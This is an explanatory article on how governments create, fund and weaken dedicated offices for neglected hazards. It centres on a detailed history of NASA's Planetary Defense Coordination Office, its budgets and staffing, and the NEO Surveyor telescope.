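# Dedicated government offices for hazards that no agency owned

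## What it means for an office to own a hazard

Governments usually assign each kind of danger to a particular department. In the United Kingdom, the environment department plans for floods and the Treasury for a breakdown in financial services, and ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do. For decades, some dangers were not assigned this way. No US agency had the job of protecting the country from an asteroid, many agencies each handled part of pandemic planning, and no one in particular was assigned to deal with failures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have responded by founding small offices. NASA, the US space agency, opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In December 2022, Congress passed a law establishing a White House office for pandemic preparedness. From 2023, the United Kingdom, the United States and other countries set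 up institutes to test advanced AI models.

An orphaned hazard is a danger that no government body is responsible for, so nobody plans for it or asks for money to address it. A hazard owner is the office that a government has formally assigned to plan for a hazard and that is accountable if the work isn't done. Whether an owner also brings lasting funding depends on how governments create and fund offices and how easily a later government can let them decline.

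### Why some dangers have no owner

Rare disasters give governments little to learn from. A town that floods every decade can improve its defences after each flood, but a global catastrophe may allow no second attempt. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argued that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for acting in advance than uncertainty about the odds. He also suggested that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar dangers.

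The case for giving a rare danger its own office usually rests on expected loss, the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability. Richard Posner, a US federal judge, calculated one such loss in his book *Catastrophe*, which Wiener (2005) reviewed. Posner valued a life at only $50,000, when US health regulators used about $7 million, and counted 12 billion people, half of them not yet born. Human extinction then costs $600 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance each year still amounts to an expected loss of $600 million a year. Wiener accepted the direction of the argument but objected that the lower the probability one is willing to consider, the more disasters one can imagine, until setting priorities becomes nearly impossible. He also cited psychologists who had found that people sometimes overstate rare and dreaded risks, so the public tends to neglect rare dangers but does not always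 do so.

A second difficulty is that a rare hazard seldom falls within one agency's responsibilities. Responding to an asteroid on course for Earth could require a space agency's telescopes, a military's missiles and a disaster agency's sirens and shelters. In 2008 Congress told the White House science office to recommend which agency should protect the country from such an object and run a deflection campaign (the National Space Society reprints the text). In letters to Congress, the office divided the job among several agencies. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats*, NASA would raise the alarm, the Federal Emergency Management Agency would warn state and local officials, and the State Department would notify other countries as needed. The office gave NASA the lead on deflection only for further analysis. A law of October 2010, now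 in the U.S. Code (2010), ordered the science office to assign a responsible agency.

Prevention also lacks visible beneficiaries, because when it succeeds, nothing unusual happens. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 officials, advisers and campaigners who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. A senior epidemiologist told them that the public health agencies of England and the United States struggled to get steady funding from year to year. Another interviewee said that when health officials ask a finance ministry for "preparedness" money, they are questioned about the return on it and have no agreed definition of the word. Studies of voters also find that they seldom reward prevention. Nathan and Hyams acknowledged that 16 people reached through personal contacts cannot represent all policymakers. In their interpretation, catastrophic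 risks are neglected partly because politicians are overstretched, almost by accident and without anyone opposing the work. If that is right, making someone responsible for these risks could change a good deal.

### Owners, coordinators and operators

The clearest official account of ownership is the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, updated in August 2023. Under this guidance, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, names a lead department for each type of emergency. The lead department must monitor, assess and try to prevent the risk, prepare and test plans, run the response and organise recovery. Leadership can pass between departments from one phase to the next. Other bodies always share responsibility for the risk, and the lead department must identify them and make sure that each knows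 its part.

The UK list covers 46 types of emergency, including severe space weather and plant pests. It does not include asteroid impact or the failure of AI systems, but these may still have an owner, because the government left a few types off the list on national security grounds. If an emergency begins and it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister and coordinates the response until a department takes over. This arrangement does little for the years of preparation beforehand.

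A coordinating office has little money or staff of its own and steers what other agencies hold. The Congressional Research Service, which writes background papers for Congress, separates arrangements in which agencies collaborate as equals from those in which a lead agency has authority to direct the others. A coordinating office without that authority depends on persuasion and on other agencies believing that the president or minister supports it.

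An operating programme, by contrast, spends its own budget on instruments, research, contracts or tests. Examples include telescope surveys and laboratories that test AI models. One office may combine several of these roles, as NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office does by also paying for sky surveys. The distinction matters when reading a budget, because a coordinating office can do its whole job with a dozen people, while an operating programme with the same money may be unable to run a single instrument. Generous research spending on a hazard also does not mean that anyone has a plan for it.

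Opinions differ on how far to concentrate these roles. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, argue for a single central body for extreme risks that would be apolitical, transparent and accountable. Some officials whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed distrusted such designs, and one expected turf battles and mission creep to defeat any new system, however well planned.

### Who creates an office, and who can end it

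Congress can create a US government office by law, the president can create one by decision, and an agency can create one within itself. An office created by law is a statutory office, and only another law can abolish it. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) recounts the main precedent, from 1973. President Nixon had asked for no further money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that Congress had established, and its head told grant recipients to begin winding down. A federal court stopped the agency head, because Congress had ordered the programme to continue and he had no power to end it. Such rulings are rare, perhaps because challengers find it hard to show the personal injury that courts require before hearing a case.

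A loosely written law protects an office less than it seems to. Many statutes assign a duty to the head of an agency without naming an office, and the head may then reassign the work. Congress has also at times given presidents temporary power to reorganise agencies, subject to its veto. That power expired in 1984. Two bills introduced in February 2025 would revive it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority*, and a House committee approved one of them the following month.

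*The President’s Reorganization Authority*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, states that a president may reorganise or abolish an office that he established, but may not override an act of Congress. He may also delegate duties that Congress gives to him personally to an official, and he or his successor may revoke the delegation at any time.

The least formal way to create an office is by internal decision. In the United States, a short housekeeping statute lets agency heads organise their own departments, and they have used it to create offices by memorandum. They can rename, merge or close those offices in the same way. NASA's planetary defence office and the US AI Safety Institute both began inside existing agencies. Writing such an office into law, or codifying it, removes the agency head's power to close it. In the United Kingdom, ministers can also set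 up a unit inside a department without legislation, and a later minister can dissolve it. Only a body created by an Act of Parliament needs another Act to end it.

### How money reaches an office

The US fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. Preparations begin more than a year ahead. According to NSF's *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) starts giving agencies guidance on spending levels and priorities in July. Agencies draft proposals, OMB makes the final decisions, and the president sends Congress a budget request in early February. For FY2027, which began on 1 October 2026, this process started in the summer of 2025.

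Congress then acts in two ways that outsiders often confuse. An authorization creates or continues a programme and may name a sum that Congress could provide, but only an appropriation supplies the money. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that, under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. An office can therefore have a firm legal basis and an authorized budget in the millions but no money.

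It also matters whether the appropriation names the office. When Congress sets aside a separate amount for a specific body and function, known as a budget line, the executive generally may not move that money to another body without new legislation. When Congress gives an agency a lump sum, the agency decides how to divide it, and the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that courts will generally not review that choice. Congressional committees often publish tables dividing up the lump sum. Agencies usually follow these tables, but they are not legally bound by them unless the law incorporates them. A small office without its own budget line competes for money every year with its parent agency's other work.

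Congress seldom finishes its annual funding bills on time, and when it is late it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that carries the previous year's funding forward. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Continuing Resolutions Were Designed to Be Stopgap Measures* counts 141 such laws since FY1998, about five a year, and in 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025 a stopgap lasted the whole year. Both chambers had passed one for FY2027 by 8 August 2026, earlier than ever, according to *Congress Starts the Continuing Resolution Process Earlier Than Ever* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists an extension of FY2026 funding and a bar on new activities among the act's standard provisions.

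Stopgap funding laws are hard on young offices. They usually bar new activities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* describes, and the bar can keep an office from starting work that Congress has already agreed in principle to fund. But "new" is defined narrowly. Under OMB guidance of August 2025 (White House, 2025), an activity is not new if an agency had authority for it in the previous year but did not carry it out. An office that stood idle may therefore resume work under a stopgap, while one that Congress has yet to fund must wait. Stopgaps also make planning harder. Even the Defense Department, which has begun all but four of the past 49 fiscal years on temporary money, does not know under a stopgap when its final appropriation will come or how large it will be, according to *Defense Budget* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

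After Congress enacts funding, the money still has to reach the office. OMB releases it in instalments, often by quarter or by project, in a step called apportionment, and the agency then passes shares to its units. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires a president to ask Congress before cancelling enacted funding. The law professors Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs concluded in *Structural Deregulation* (2021) that the act does not effectively stop presidents from manipulating agency resources. Many appropriations lapse at the end of the fiscal year, so a delay of some months can be enough to make an agency lose the money.

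The British system looks steadier. In a Spending Review, the Treasury sets each department's limits for several years. The June 2025 review fixed day-to-day budgets to 2028–29 and investment budgets to 2029–30. Parliament still votes on the money annually, but a government with a majority in the House of Commons almost always gets what it asks for, so a published UK plan is a much more reliable guide to actual funding than a US budget request. This certainty applies mainly to the department as a whole. A small unit usually depends on how its department divides the budget, and a minister can change that division without a vote on the unit itself.

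### Shrinking an office without abolishing it

Abolishing an office attracts attention, and abolishing one created by statute takes a law. Freeman and Jacobs described less visible ways to weaken an agency, which they called structural deregulation: understaffing it, leaving it without permanent leaders, moving its resources, sidelining its experts, burying it in busywork and damaging its reputation. An agency that repeals a rule normally has to follow a public procedure and may have to defend the repeal in court, but management and personnel decisions are largely exempt from such procedures.

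The simplest way to disable a small office is to leave its posts empty. Four resignations and a hiring freeze can be enough to stop an office of ten people from functioning. Offices staffed with detailees, employees whom other agencies lend and can call back, are also easy to empty. Detailees cost the office little, which makes them attractive at the start, but a new administration can send them back without dismissing anyone. An agency head can also spend a lump sum elsewhere, OMB can release funds late, and an office's own head can decline to request money, as Mick Mulvaney did when he took over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to the law article *Administrative Sabotage*.

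Leaders can also keep an office's staff and budget but change its purpose. They may rename the office, as the Commerce Department did with the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, or give it a new task under the old name. They may also stop it from publishing, so that its work continues but Congress, other agencies and the public don't see it.

None of these acts proves bad faith, since new governments have priorities of their own. The practical test is whether the office can still do its job. Freeman and Jacobs distinguish ordinary policy swings from attempts to incapacitate an institution. They found such attempts under Nixon, under Reagan and in Trump's first term, and they expected that presidents of either party could use the same tools. In *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (2025), they applied their account to the opening weeks of his second term.

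### Five measures of an office's condition

An office's legal existence is not enough to show that it owns a hazard. In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, Bednar (2025) distinguishes, for agencies in general, between a president's control over an agency and the agency having enough experienced people to carry out policy. A president who wants to make policy needs both. Similarly, a hazard office can exist in law but have no staff. Five measures, taken separately, give a fuller account of ownership.

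| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal survival | Whether the law, order or internal decision behind the office still stands, and whether the office or a successor exists | An office may survive on paper with no staff |
| Money in real terms | The amount enacted or allotted for each year, adjusted for inflation | Multi-year totals and authorized sums look like annual budgets |
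| Staff | Full-time equivalents (one person working full time for a year), with detailees and vacancies shown separately | A steady total can hide the loss of a director or of the specialists |
| Task | The duties in the office's current instructions, compared with those at its founding | A new name may leave the work unchanged, and an old name may cover new work |
| Output | Plans, exercises, tests, surveys, warnings and publications | Secret work leaves no public trace, and results can lag cuts by years |

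The inflation adjustment is easy to overlook because a flat budget looks stable. If prices rise by 3% a year, an office that receives $10 million every year loses 11% of its purchasing power over four years, even though no one voted for a cut.

The money row excludes budget requests and includes appropriations only when there is evidence that the office received them. The president's budget is a set of recommendations that Congress need not adopt, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on the president's role, so a proposal to double an office's budget or eliminate the office does not itself change its funding. A request shows what the president wants, and it can do damage before Congress acts. Staff may leave, and managers may start winding the office down, as the head of the Office of Economic Opportunity did in 1973. Those effects appear in the staff and output figures.

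## NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office

NASA searched for dangerous asteroids for almost two decades before it opened an office for the task. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. Fragments of them enter the atmosphere every day and nearly all burn up, but a large object could destroy a city. *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, gives NASA's estimates of how often large objects hit Earth. An object more than 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, strikes about once in 5,000 years, and one more than a kilometre across, which would affect the whole planet, about once in a million years.

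### A duty without money

NASA began holding workshops on the hazard in 1992 and concluded that a survey could find most of the objects over 1 kilometre within a decade. Two years later the House science committee asked NASA for such a catalogue, and in 1998 the agency set up a programme to coordinate the search. From FY2002 to FY2009 the programme received only about $4 million a year and paid for fewer than 20 projects. By July 2014 astronomers had found 862 objects of about a kilometre or more, which NASA estimated was about 95% of the total.

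Congress set NASA a much harder goal in December 2005, when it passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act. The act required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, and it added warning of asteroid impacts and protecting against them to the agency's legal purposes. But Congress provided no money for the new task, as Casey Dreier pointed out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). Dreier heads space policy at The Planetary Society, a membership group that lobbies for space exploration and planetary defence. For five years after the law passed, he wrote, NASA spent less on the search each year than its headquarters spent on staff travel.

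In 2010 the National Research Council concluded that NASA would miss the 2020 deadline for lack of resources. It said NASA could finish by 2030 by using an infrared space telescope alongside ground telescopes if speed mattered most, or large ground telescopes alone if cost mattered most. The same year a task force of the NASA Advisory Council, a panel that advises the agency's head, recommended that NASA create an office for planetary defence. NASA did so more than five years later.

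On 15 February 2013 an object about 18 metres across exploded 23 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs. It blew out windows, destroyed buildings and injured more than 1,000 people. Research at the time suggested that such an event happens every 30 to 40 years, more often over ocean than over towns. The 2005 survey would not have found the object even if it had been completed, because the object was far below the survey's 140-metre threshold.

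### The 2014 audit

By the time the Inspector General's auditors began work, the search budget had grown about tenfold, to $40 million in FY2014, but its management had hardly changed. One programme executive ran it from headquarters with no dedicated staff. In FY2013 he oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards worth $20.5 million. He helped choose the proposal reviewers, recommended the winners, monitored their work and approved further payments. He told the auditors that his superiors had always followed his recommendations. The auditors found no fraud but concluded that one person should not control every step.

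The auditors gave examples of problems caused by the lack of staff. NASA had awarded $6.5 million over five years to a Massachusetts laboratory's survey, whose detections had fallen steeply after it retired its main telescope. The centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that collects the world's asteroid observations had no emergency generator, and the terms of its grant were too loose for the executive to do anything about it. He had also used grants to build and run observatories where the auditors thought the law called for contracts. He said that formal contracting was difficult without staff support.

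The programme also had no plan, and its managers could not say what resources they needed or when NASA would reach the 2005 goal. They had no formal agreement with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) or the State Department about warnings, or with the Defense and Energy departments in case stopping an asteroid required a nuclear explosion. NASA estimated that it had found about 10% of the objects over 140 metres, with six years left to reach 90%. The executive thought the programme needed at least four to six full-time employees.

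The Inspector General made five recommendations, and NASA accepted all of them, with deadlines in 2015. The first was to turn the search into a formal programme under NASA's standard rules, with a strategic plan, a schedule and cost estimates. Another was to work out how many staff the programme needed.

### NASA opens the office

On 7 January 2016 NASA announced that it had formalised its existing programme as the Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO) (JPL, *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation*, 2016). NASA made the change by internal decision. The office started with the programme's existing projects and stayed in the Planetary Science Division of the agency's science directorate. Lindley Johnson, the programme's longtime executive, kept that job and added the title of Planetary Defense Officer (*NASA Establishes Planetary Defense Coordination Office*).

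NASA officials used the 2014 audit to justify creating the office, according to a second audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The B612 Foundation, a non-profit that had campaigned on asteroid defence for 14 years, also credited the 2014 audit in *Our response to the NASA Planetary Defense Office* (2016). The foundation welcomed the office's charter, which gave NASA the lead in coordinating the US response to an impact and set a target of finding objects larger than 30 to 50 metres. That target goes well beyond what Congress had asked for in 2005.

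The coordinating role was new. In *Planetary Defense Coordination Office Brief*, Johnson (2016) described the mission as leading national and international efforts to detect possible impacts, assess their likely effects and develop ways to limit the harm. In May 2016, NASA (2016) presented a chart of the office with posts for public communications, policy development, deflection research, emergency response and the search for possible impactors.

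Congress returned to planetary defence in 2022, in a NASA authorization act within the CHIPS and Science Act. According to the 2025 auditors, the act requires NASA to prioritize its space telescope for finding asteroids and to report every year until it meets the 90% goal. The act may also require NASA to maintain the office, which would make the office statutory, but the auditors do not mention this requirement.

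### From a detection to a warning

The office operates no telescopes itself, but its Near-Earth Object Observations Program pays survey teams to search the sky, chiefly the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii. When a team spots a possible new object, it sends the measured positions to the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, which NASA funds to serve astronomers worldwide. The centre's computers compare the positions with the orbits of known objects. If nothing matches, the centre calculates a first orbit and publishes it so that other observatories can look for the object and confirm it. The centre handles more than 50 million observations a year, according to the Space Foundation's hearing summary, *U.S. House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee*.

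The data then go to the Center for Near-Earth Object Studies at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which runs two automated systems. Scout assesses newly found objects, and Sentry checks confirmed ones for possible impacts over the next century. Early estimates are rough because a few nights of observations fit many possible orbits. NASA therefore pays for follow-up by other telescopes, and by radar if the object comes close enough, to narrow down the orbit and measure size, shape, rotation and composition.

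A formal warning begins when an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The office then notifies senior NASA officials, who send the notification to the White House, Congress and other departments. NASA also coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of more than 70 observatories, space agencies and individual astronomers, and in that role informs the United Nations. If the object threatens the United States, FEMA leads preparations on the ground, and NASA advises it on the time, place and effects of the impact. NASA's founding announcement, in the Vatican Observatory's *NASA Announces Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO)*, describes this division of work.

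NASA last used the procedure for the asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile belonging to ATLAS, another survey that NASA funds, found it in December 2024. Fox (2025), NASA's science chief, told a House subcommittee that it was about as big as a 15-storey building. By the end of January JPL had calculated a 1% chance of impact on 22 December 2032, and NASA sent out its notifications. The odds kept rising for a time, until further observations in February reduced them to almost nothing.

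The scientific part of this chain is older than the office. In the early hours of 1 January 2014, the Catalina team found an asteroid two or three metres wide. The Minor Planet Center and JPL each calculated that it would enter the atmosphere that evening, most likely off West Africa, and they were right. NASA had no official procedure at the time for passing such a warning to the rest of the government. It adopted one after the audit.

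Most of the office's other coordination work also dates from after 2014. NASA now has memorandums of understanding with the Space Force, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, and a charter with FEMA. Scientific American reported in early 2016 that NASA and FEMA would use the charter to run a working group on impact emergencies, meeting twice a year at first. The two agencies have held five joint exercises since April 2013, about one every two years. NASA also belongs to a forum of space agencies that drafts recommendations for missions against an approaching asteroid. The 2023 national strategy for planetary defence gave tasks to more than a dozen federal bodies and named NASA in all six goals. By the definitions used here, NASA owns the detection of the hazard and shares responsibility for the response.

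### One full-time employee

The office's duties grew, but it had few staff. Officials told the NASA Office of Inspector General that since 2016 it has averaged about 4.5 full-time equivalents, spread across seven or eight mostly part-time employees. That is at the low end of what the programme executive requested in 2014, before the agreements, exercises and space missions. By December 2024 the Planetary Defense Officer and the manager of the search programme both held their posts on an acting basis. In May 2025 the office had one full-time civil servant and one contractor, and part-time staff brought the total to about three full-time equivalents.

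NASA's own staff had reported the problem before the auditors returned. In July 2023 NASA's policy office drafted an independent study of how the agency organised planetary defence. The study described inadequate staffing and tough competition for money inside the science directorate. NASA never released it, because officials expected the directorate and the agency's leaders to object. In September 2023 PDCO proposed its own reorganisation, with a more senior rank for its head and a deputy, but by January 2025 nobody had acted on the proposal. One official in the parent division agreed that the head's duties justified the higher rank but said that other posts had priority. In March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing the policy office as part of a government-wide restructuring. By then the division's leaders were under a hiring freeze.

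The office's main weakness, understaffing, had little to do with changes of president. NASA opened the office in the last year of Obama's presidency. It kept the same name and duties under Trump, Biden and Trump again, and it was understaffed throughout. The hiring freeze of 2025 made the vacancies harder to fill, but two proposals to strengthen the office had already stalled under Biden.

The auditors attributed part of the weakness to how the office was set up. In 2014 they had recommended a formal programme under NASA's standard rules, but NASA instead built what its managers call a hybrid, a small team that oversees space missions outside the agency's usual processes. In FY2023 it had the smallest budget of the four offices in its division, $135.5 million, and was the only one managed this way. The office had 42 tasks under eight goals in NASA's strategy, and the auditors found little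 or no means of measuring progress on four of those goals. Some NASA offices did not know they had a role in the strategy. In 2025 the auditors again recommended a proper governance structure.

The office also fits awkwardly within its parent division, whose scientists mostly want to learn how planets formed, because planetary defence exists to protect people. A National Academies committee warned in 2019 that asteroid-hunting missions were at a disadvantage when they competed with exploratory science for the same money.

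### Planetary defence funding, year by year

The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Dreier compiled the figures for FY2009 to FY2019 from NASA's budget documents and congressional reports. DART is the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into the small asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022, changing its orbit around a larger companion. NEO Surveyor is the infrared space telescope that NASA plans to launch by June 2028.

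| Fiscal year | President's request | Total received | DART | NEO Surveyor | Search, tracking and other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – | – | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – | – | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – | – | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – | – | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | – | – | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – | – | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | – | – | 40.0 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.4 | – | 43.6 |
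| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 16.1 | – | 43.9 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 | – | 35.0 |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | 98.0 | – | 59.0 |
| 2020 (not final) | 150.0 | 160.0 | 72.4 | – | 87.6 |
| 2021 (projected) | – | 150.0 | 66.4 | – | 83.6 |
| 2022 (projected) | – | 150.0 | 9.1 | – | 140.9 |
| 2023 | – | 135.5 | – | 90.0 | 45.5 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | 41.0 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | 300.0 | – |

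A dash marks an empty cell, not a zero. The FY2020 total is a House proposal and the next two rows are NASA projections from 2019, so none of the three is evidence of what the office achieved. The FY2023 total comes from the 2025 audit, and the last cell in that row is that total minus the telescope's funding. The FY2025 figure is the search programme's budget. NASA's FY2027 request omits actual spending for FY2025, the last completed year, so the usual official check on that figure is missing. The Planetary Society criticised this departure from past practice. For FY2026, House and Senate negotiators settled on $300 million for the telescope, according to *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report*.

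Dreier puts the FY2011 budget at $7.8 million, while the 2014 auditors reported about $20 million a year from FY2011 to FY2013. The auditors may have counted the FY2011 request, which Dreier lists as $20.8 million. Congress funded all of FY2011 through a stopgap law, which would also explain why a fivefold increase came a year late.

DART's entries total about $309 million, and roughly half of that falls in years for which Dreier had only proposed or projected figures. At its peak in FY2019, the mission received 62% of all planetary defence money.

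### How much growth the office can claim

The White House requested $50 million for FY2016 in early 2015, and NASA opened the office three months into that fiscal year. FY2016 was therefore the last budget the office could not have influenced. Funding rose from $3.7 million in FY2009 to $50 million in FY2016, and then to $157 million in FY2019.

DART accounts for $91.6 million, or 86%, of the budget increase after the office opened. Everything else grew by $15.4 million, about 10% of the decade's total growth. This makes the 70% of dollar growth that came after the opening weaker evidence for the office than it appears. Starting from FY2015 instead changes these shares by only a few percentage points. Proportional growth was also larger before the office existed, with the budget growing more than thirteenfold, compared with about threefold in the three years after.

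Funding for the steady base of search and tracking has done worse since. It was $43.6 million in FY2016, about $45.5 million in FY2023 and $41 million in FY2025. The high point was $59 million in FY2019, which may include early work on the telescope, which had its first formal review in 2018. The FY2025 figure was almost exactly what the whole programme received in FY2014. US consumer prices rose by more than a third over those eleven years, so search and tracking would have needed about $55 million in FY2025 to match the purchasing power of the FY2014 budget. The programme's boundaries shifted a little in that time, but not enough to turn this decline into growth.

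### Rival explanations for the money

Dreier thinks the Chelyabinsk explosion probably did not cause funding to double in FY2014, because the White House had already settled its request before the explosion. Congress voted on the money afterwards, so the explosion may have made the increase easier to pass. But Congress had also funded the request in full in FY2012, without such an event, so full funding in FY2014 needs no special explanation.

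The Obama administration's plans for astronauts fit the dates better. In early 2010 the White House cancelled a programme to return people to the Moon and turned to other destinations, including asteroids. In the same budget it proposed raising the search budget from $3.8 million to about $20 million, and it told Congress that asteroids might serve as "destinations and resources" for exploration. In the FY2014 request NASA proposed moving a small asteroid into lunar orbit for astronauts to visit. It asked Congress to double the search budget, partly to find a suitable asteroid.

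This explanation is stronger than the others for the years before 2016 because it rests on NASA's written justifications as well as on timing. It is less secure for the first increase than for the second, because the National Research Council's report also came out in early 2010 and NASA cited it in the same request, so either could have been decisive. The astronaut plan also doesn't explain later funding. The Trump administration dropped the asteroid mission in 2017, and funding for work other than DART fell to $35 million in FY2018 but recovered to $59 million a year later.

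Support from Congress explains much of the next phase. In FY2017 and FY2018 Congress gave planetary defence $36 million more than the president had requested, and DART's budget grew by about as much over the two years. NASA did not formally propose the mission until FY2019. Dreier infers that the likely reason for Congress's interest was the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART and had no other planetary mission coming up as it finished building a solar probe.

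The office also gave NASA a place to fund spacecraft. In FY2018 NASA renamed its asteroid search "Planetary Defense" and moved it from a research account to its own budget line, alongside Mars exploration. It also set up a series of planetary defence missions, starting with DART, which at $98 million a year would have fit poorly in a budget line for small observatory grants. But the office struggled to get money for its next mission, the NEO Surveyor telescope, until a National Academies study and the enthusiasm of NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, broke the deadlock for a time, according to *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*.

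In 2014, auditors objected that the programme still had one manager although its budget had grown tenfold, and NASA created the office in response. It is clearer that the growing budget led to the office than that the office increased the budget.

Dreier later summarized his account in The Planetary Society's slides *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, writing that "external events drive policy" and "internal events drive funding". That matches the record up to 2019 fairly well, though he works for a group that campaigns for this money and draws his lesson from a single agency. The dates show that the office did not cause the growth before 2016 and that Chelyabinsk did not cause the FY2014 request. But the office's effect cannot be separated from that of DART's supporters in Congress, because both were at work in the same years and there is no comparable agency without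 such an office.

### Progress towards the 140-metre goal

NASA missed the 2020 deadline. As of April 2025, it estimated that astronomers had found about 45% of the objects 140 metres or larger, half of what Congress had asked for. Progress since 2014 is hard to measure because the figures for that year differ. Auditors reported about 10% at the time, but in 2025 the NASA Office of Inspector General gave 24% for the same date. Both percentages depend on the total number of such objects, which NASA estimates from the asteroids visible in one part of the sky. The difference is most likely due to a revision of that estimate.

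By the later figures, coverage rose 21 percentage points in a little over ten years, or about two points a year. At that rate, NASA would reach 90% in the late 2040s. Officials gave Dreier's readers a similar estimate in 2019, predicting that a space telescope would meet the goal 15 years sooner than ground telescopes could.

Astronomers knew of about 11,230 near-Earth objects of all sizes in July 2014 and more than 13,500 when NASA announced the office, an increase of about 1,500 a year. By April 2025 they knew of more than 38,000, an increase of about 2,600 a year since the founding. The office paid for most of the surveys behind that increase, but some of the credit belongs to decisions made before the office existed. NASA made its first $5 million grant for ATLAS, the system that found 2024 YR4, in January 2013.

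Asteroid detection still has significant gaps. In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres across on the day it passed Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit. In June 2020 they found another, between 50 and 200 metres across, only after it had passed closer than the Moon. The auditors wrote that if the second asteroid had hit, it would have left a crater 3.5 kilometres wide and flattened buildings more than 20 kilometres away.

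## NEO Surveyor and the threatened cuts to NASA science

NASA is building the Near-Earth Object Surveyor (NEO Surveyor), a space telescope to find asteroids that ground surveys miss. Its development budget is $1.2 billion, about 30 times what the planetary defence office spends on search and tracking in a year, so it is the best test of whether the office can protect a costly programme. In 2022 NASA itself proposed cutting the telescope's funding by about three-quarters. In 2025 and again in 2026, the White House proposed cutting NASA science as a whole by nearly half.

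### Why the search needs infrared from space

Most asteroid surveys detect reflected sunlight. An asteroid that reflects 5% of the light falling on it looks as bright as one that is half as wide and reflects 20%. Visible-light telescopes therefore have trouble telling large, dark objects from small, shiny ones, according to Clarksville Online's *NASA's NEO Surveyor* (2024).

Heat is a better guide to size. The dark asteroid absorbs 95% of the sunlight and the shiny one 80%, and both re-emit that energy as infrared radiation. Because those percentages are close, the heat they emit depends mostly on size. NEO Surveyor will photograph the same patch of sky at two infrared wavelengths, which astronomers can use to work out an object's temperature and then its diameter, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*.

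The atmosphere absorbs much of this radiation and glows at similar wavelengths, so the telescope has to be in space. Some asteroids also approach from the direction of the Sun, where ground telescopes can hardly look because they work at night. NEO Surveyor will sit about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth on the sunward side, near a point where a spacecraft can hold its position with little fuel. A six-metre shade will block the Sun's glare and help keep the detectors cold, so the telescope won't need a coolant that would eventually run out.

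NASA wants the mission to find at least two-thirds of the unknown objects larger than 140 metres in five years. About 45% are already known, so that would raise the total to about 82%. Amy Mainzer, the astronomer who leads the mission, told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that the telescope would reach Congress's 90% target within 10 to 12 years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). NASA has said the work would take at least 30 years without the telescope.

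### Losing as science, winning as planetary defence

NASA took more than 15 years to commit to the telescope. Between the mid-2000s and 2015, Mainzer's team proposed it three times, as NEOCam, to Discovery, the agency's competition for smaller planetary science missions. It never won. In January 2017 NASA chose two other asteroid missions but gave the team money to keep working.

The National Academies committee that warned about such contests in 2019 also advised NASA not to make planetary defence missions compete against science missions. That September NASA took the telescope out of the competition and made it a directed mission, one that headquarters assigns. NASA paid for it from the planetary defence budget, which by then had its own line. Three rounds of competition had failed to get the telescope built, so this change is the clearest benefit it has had from the office.

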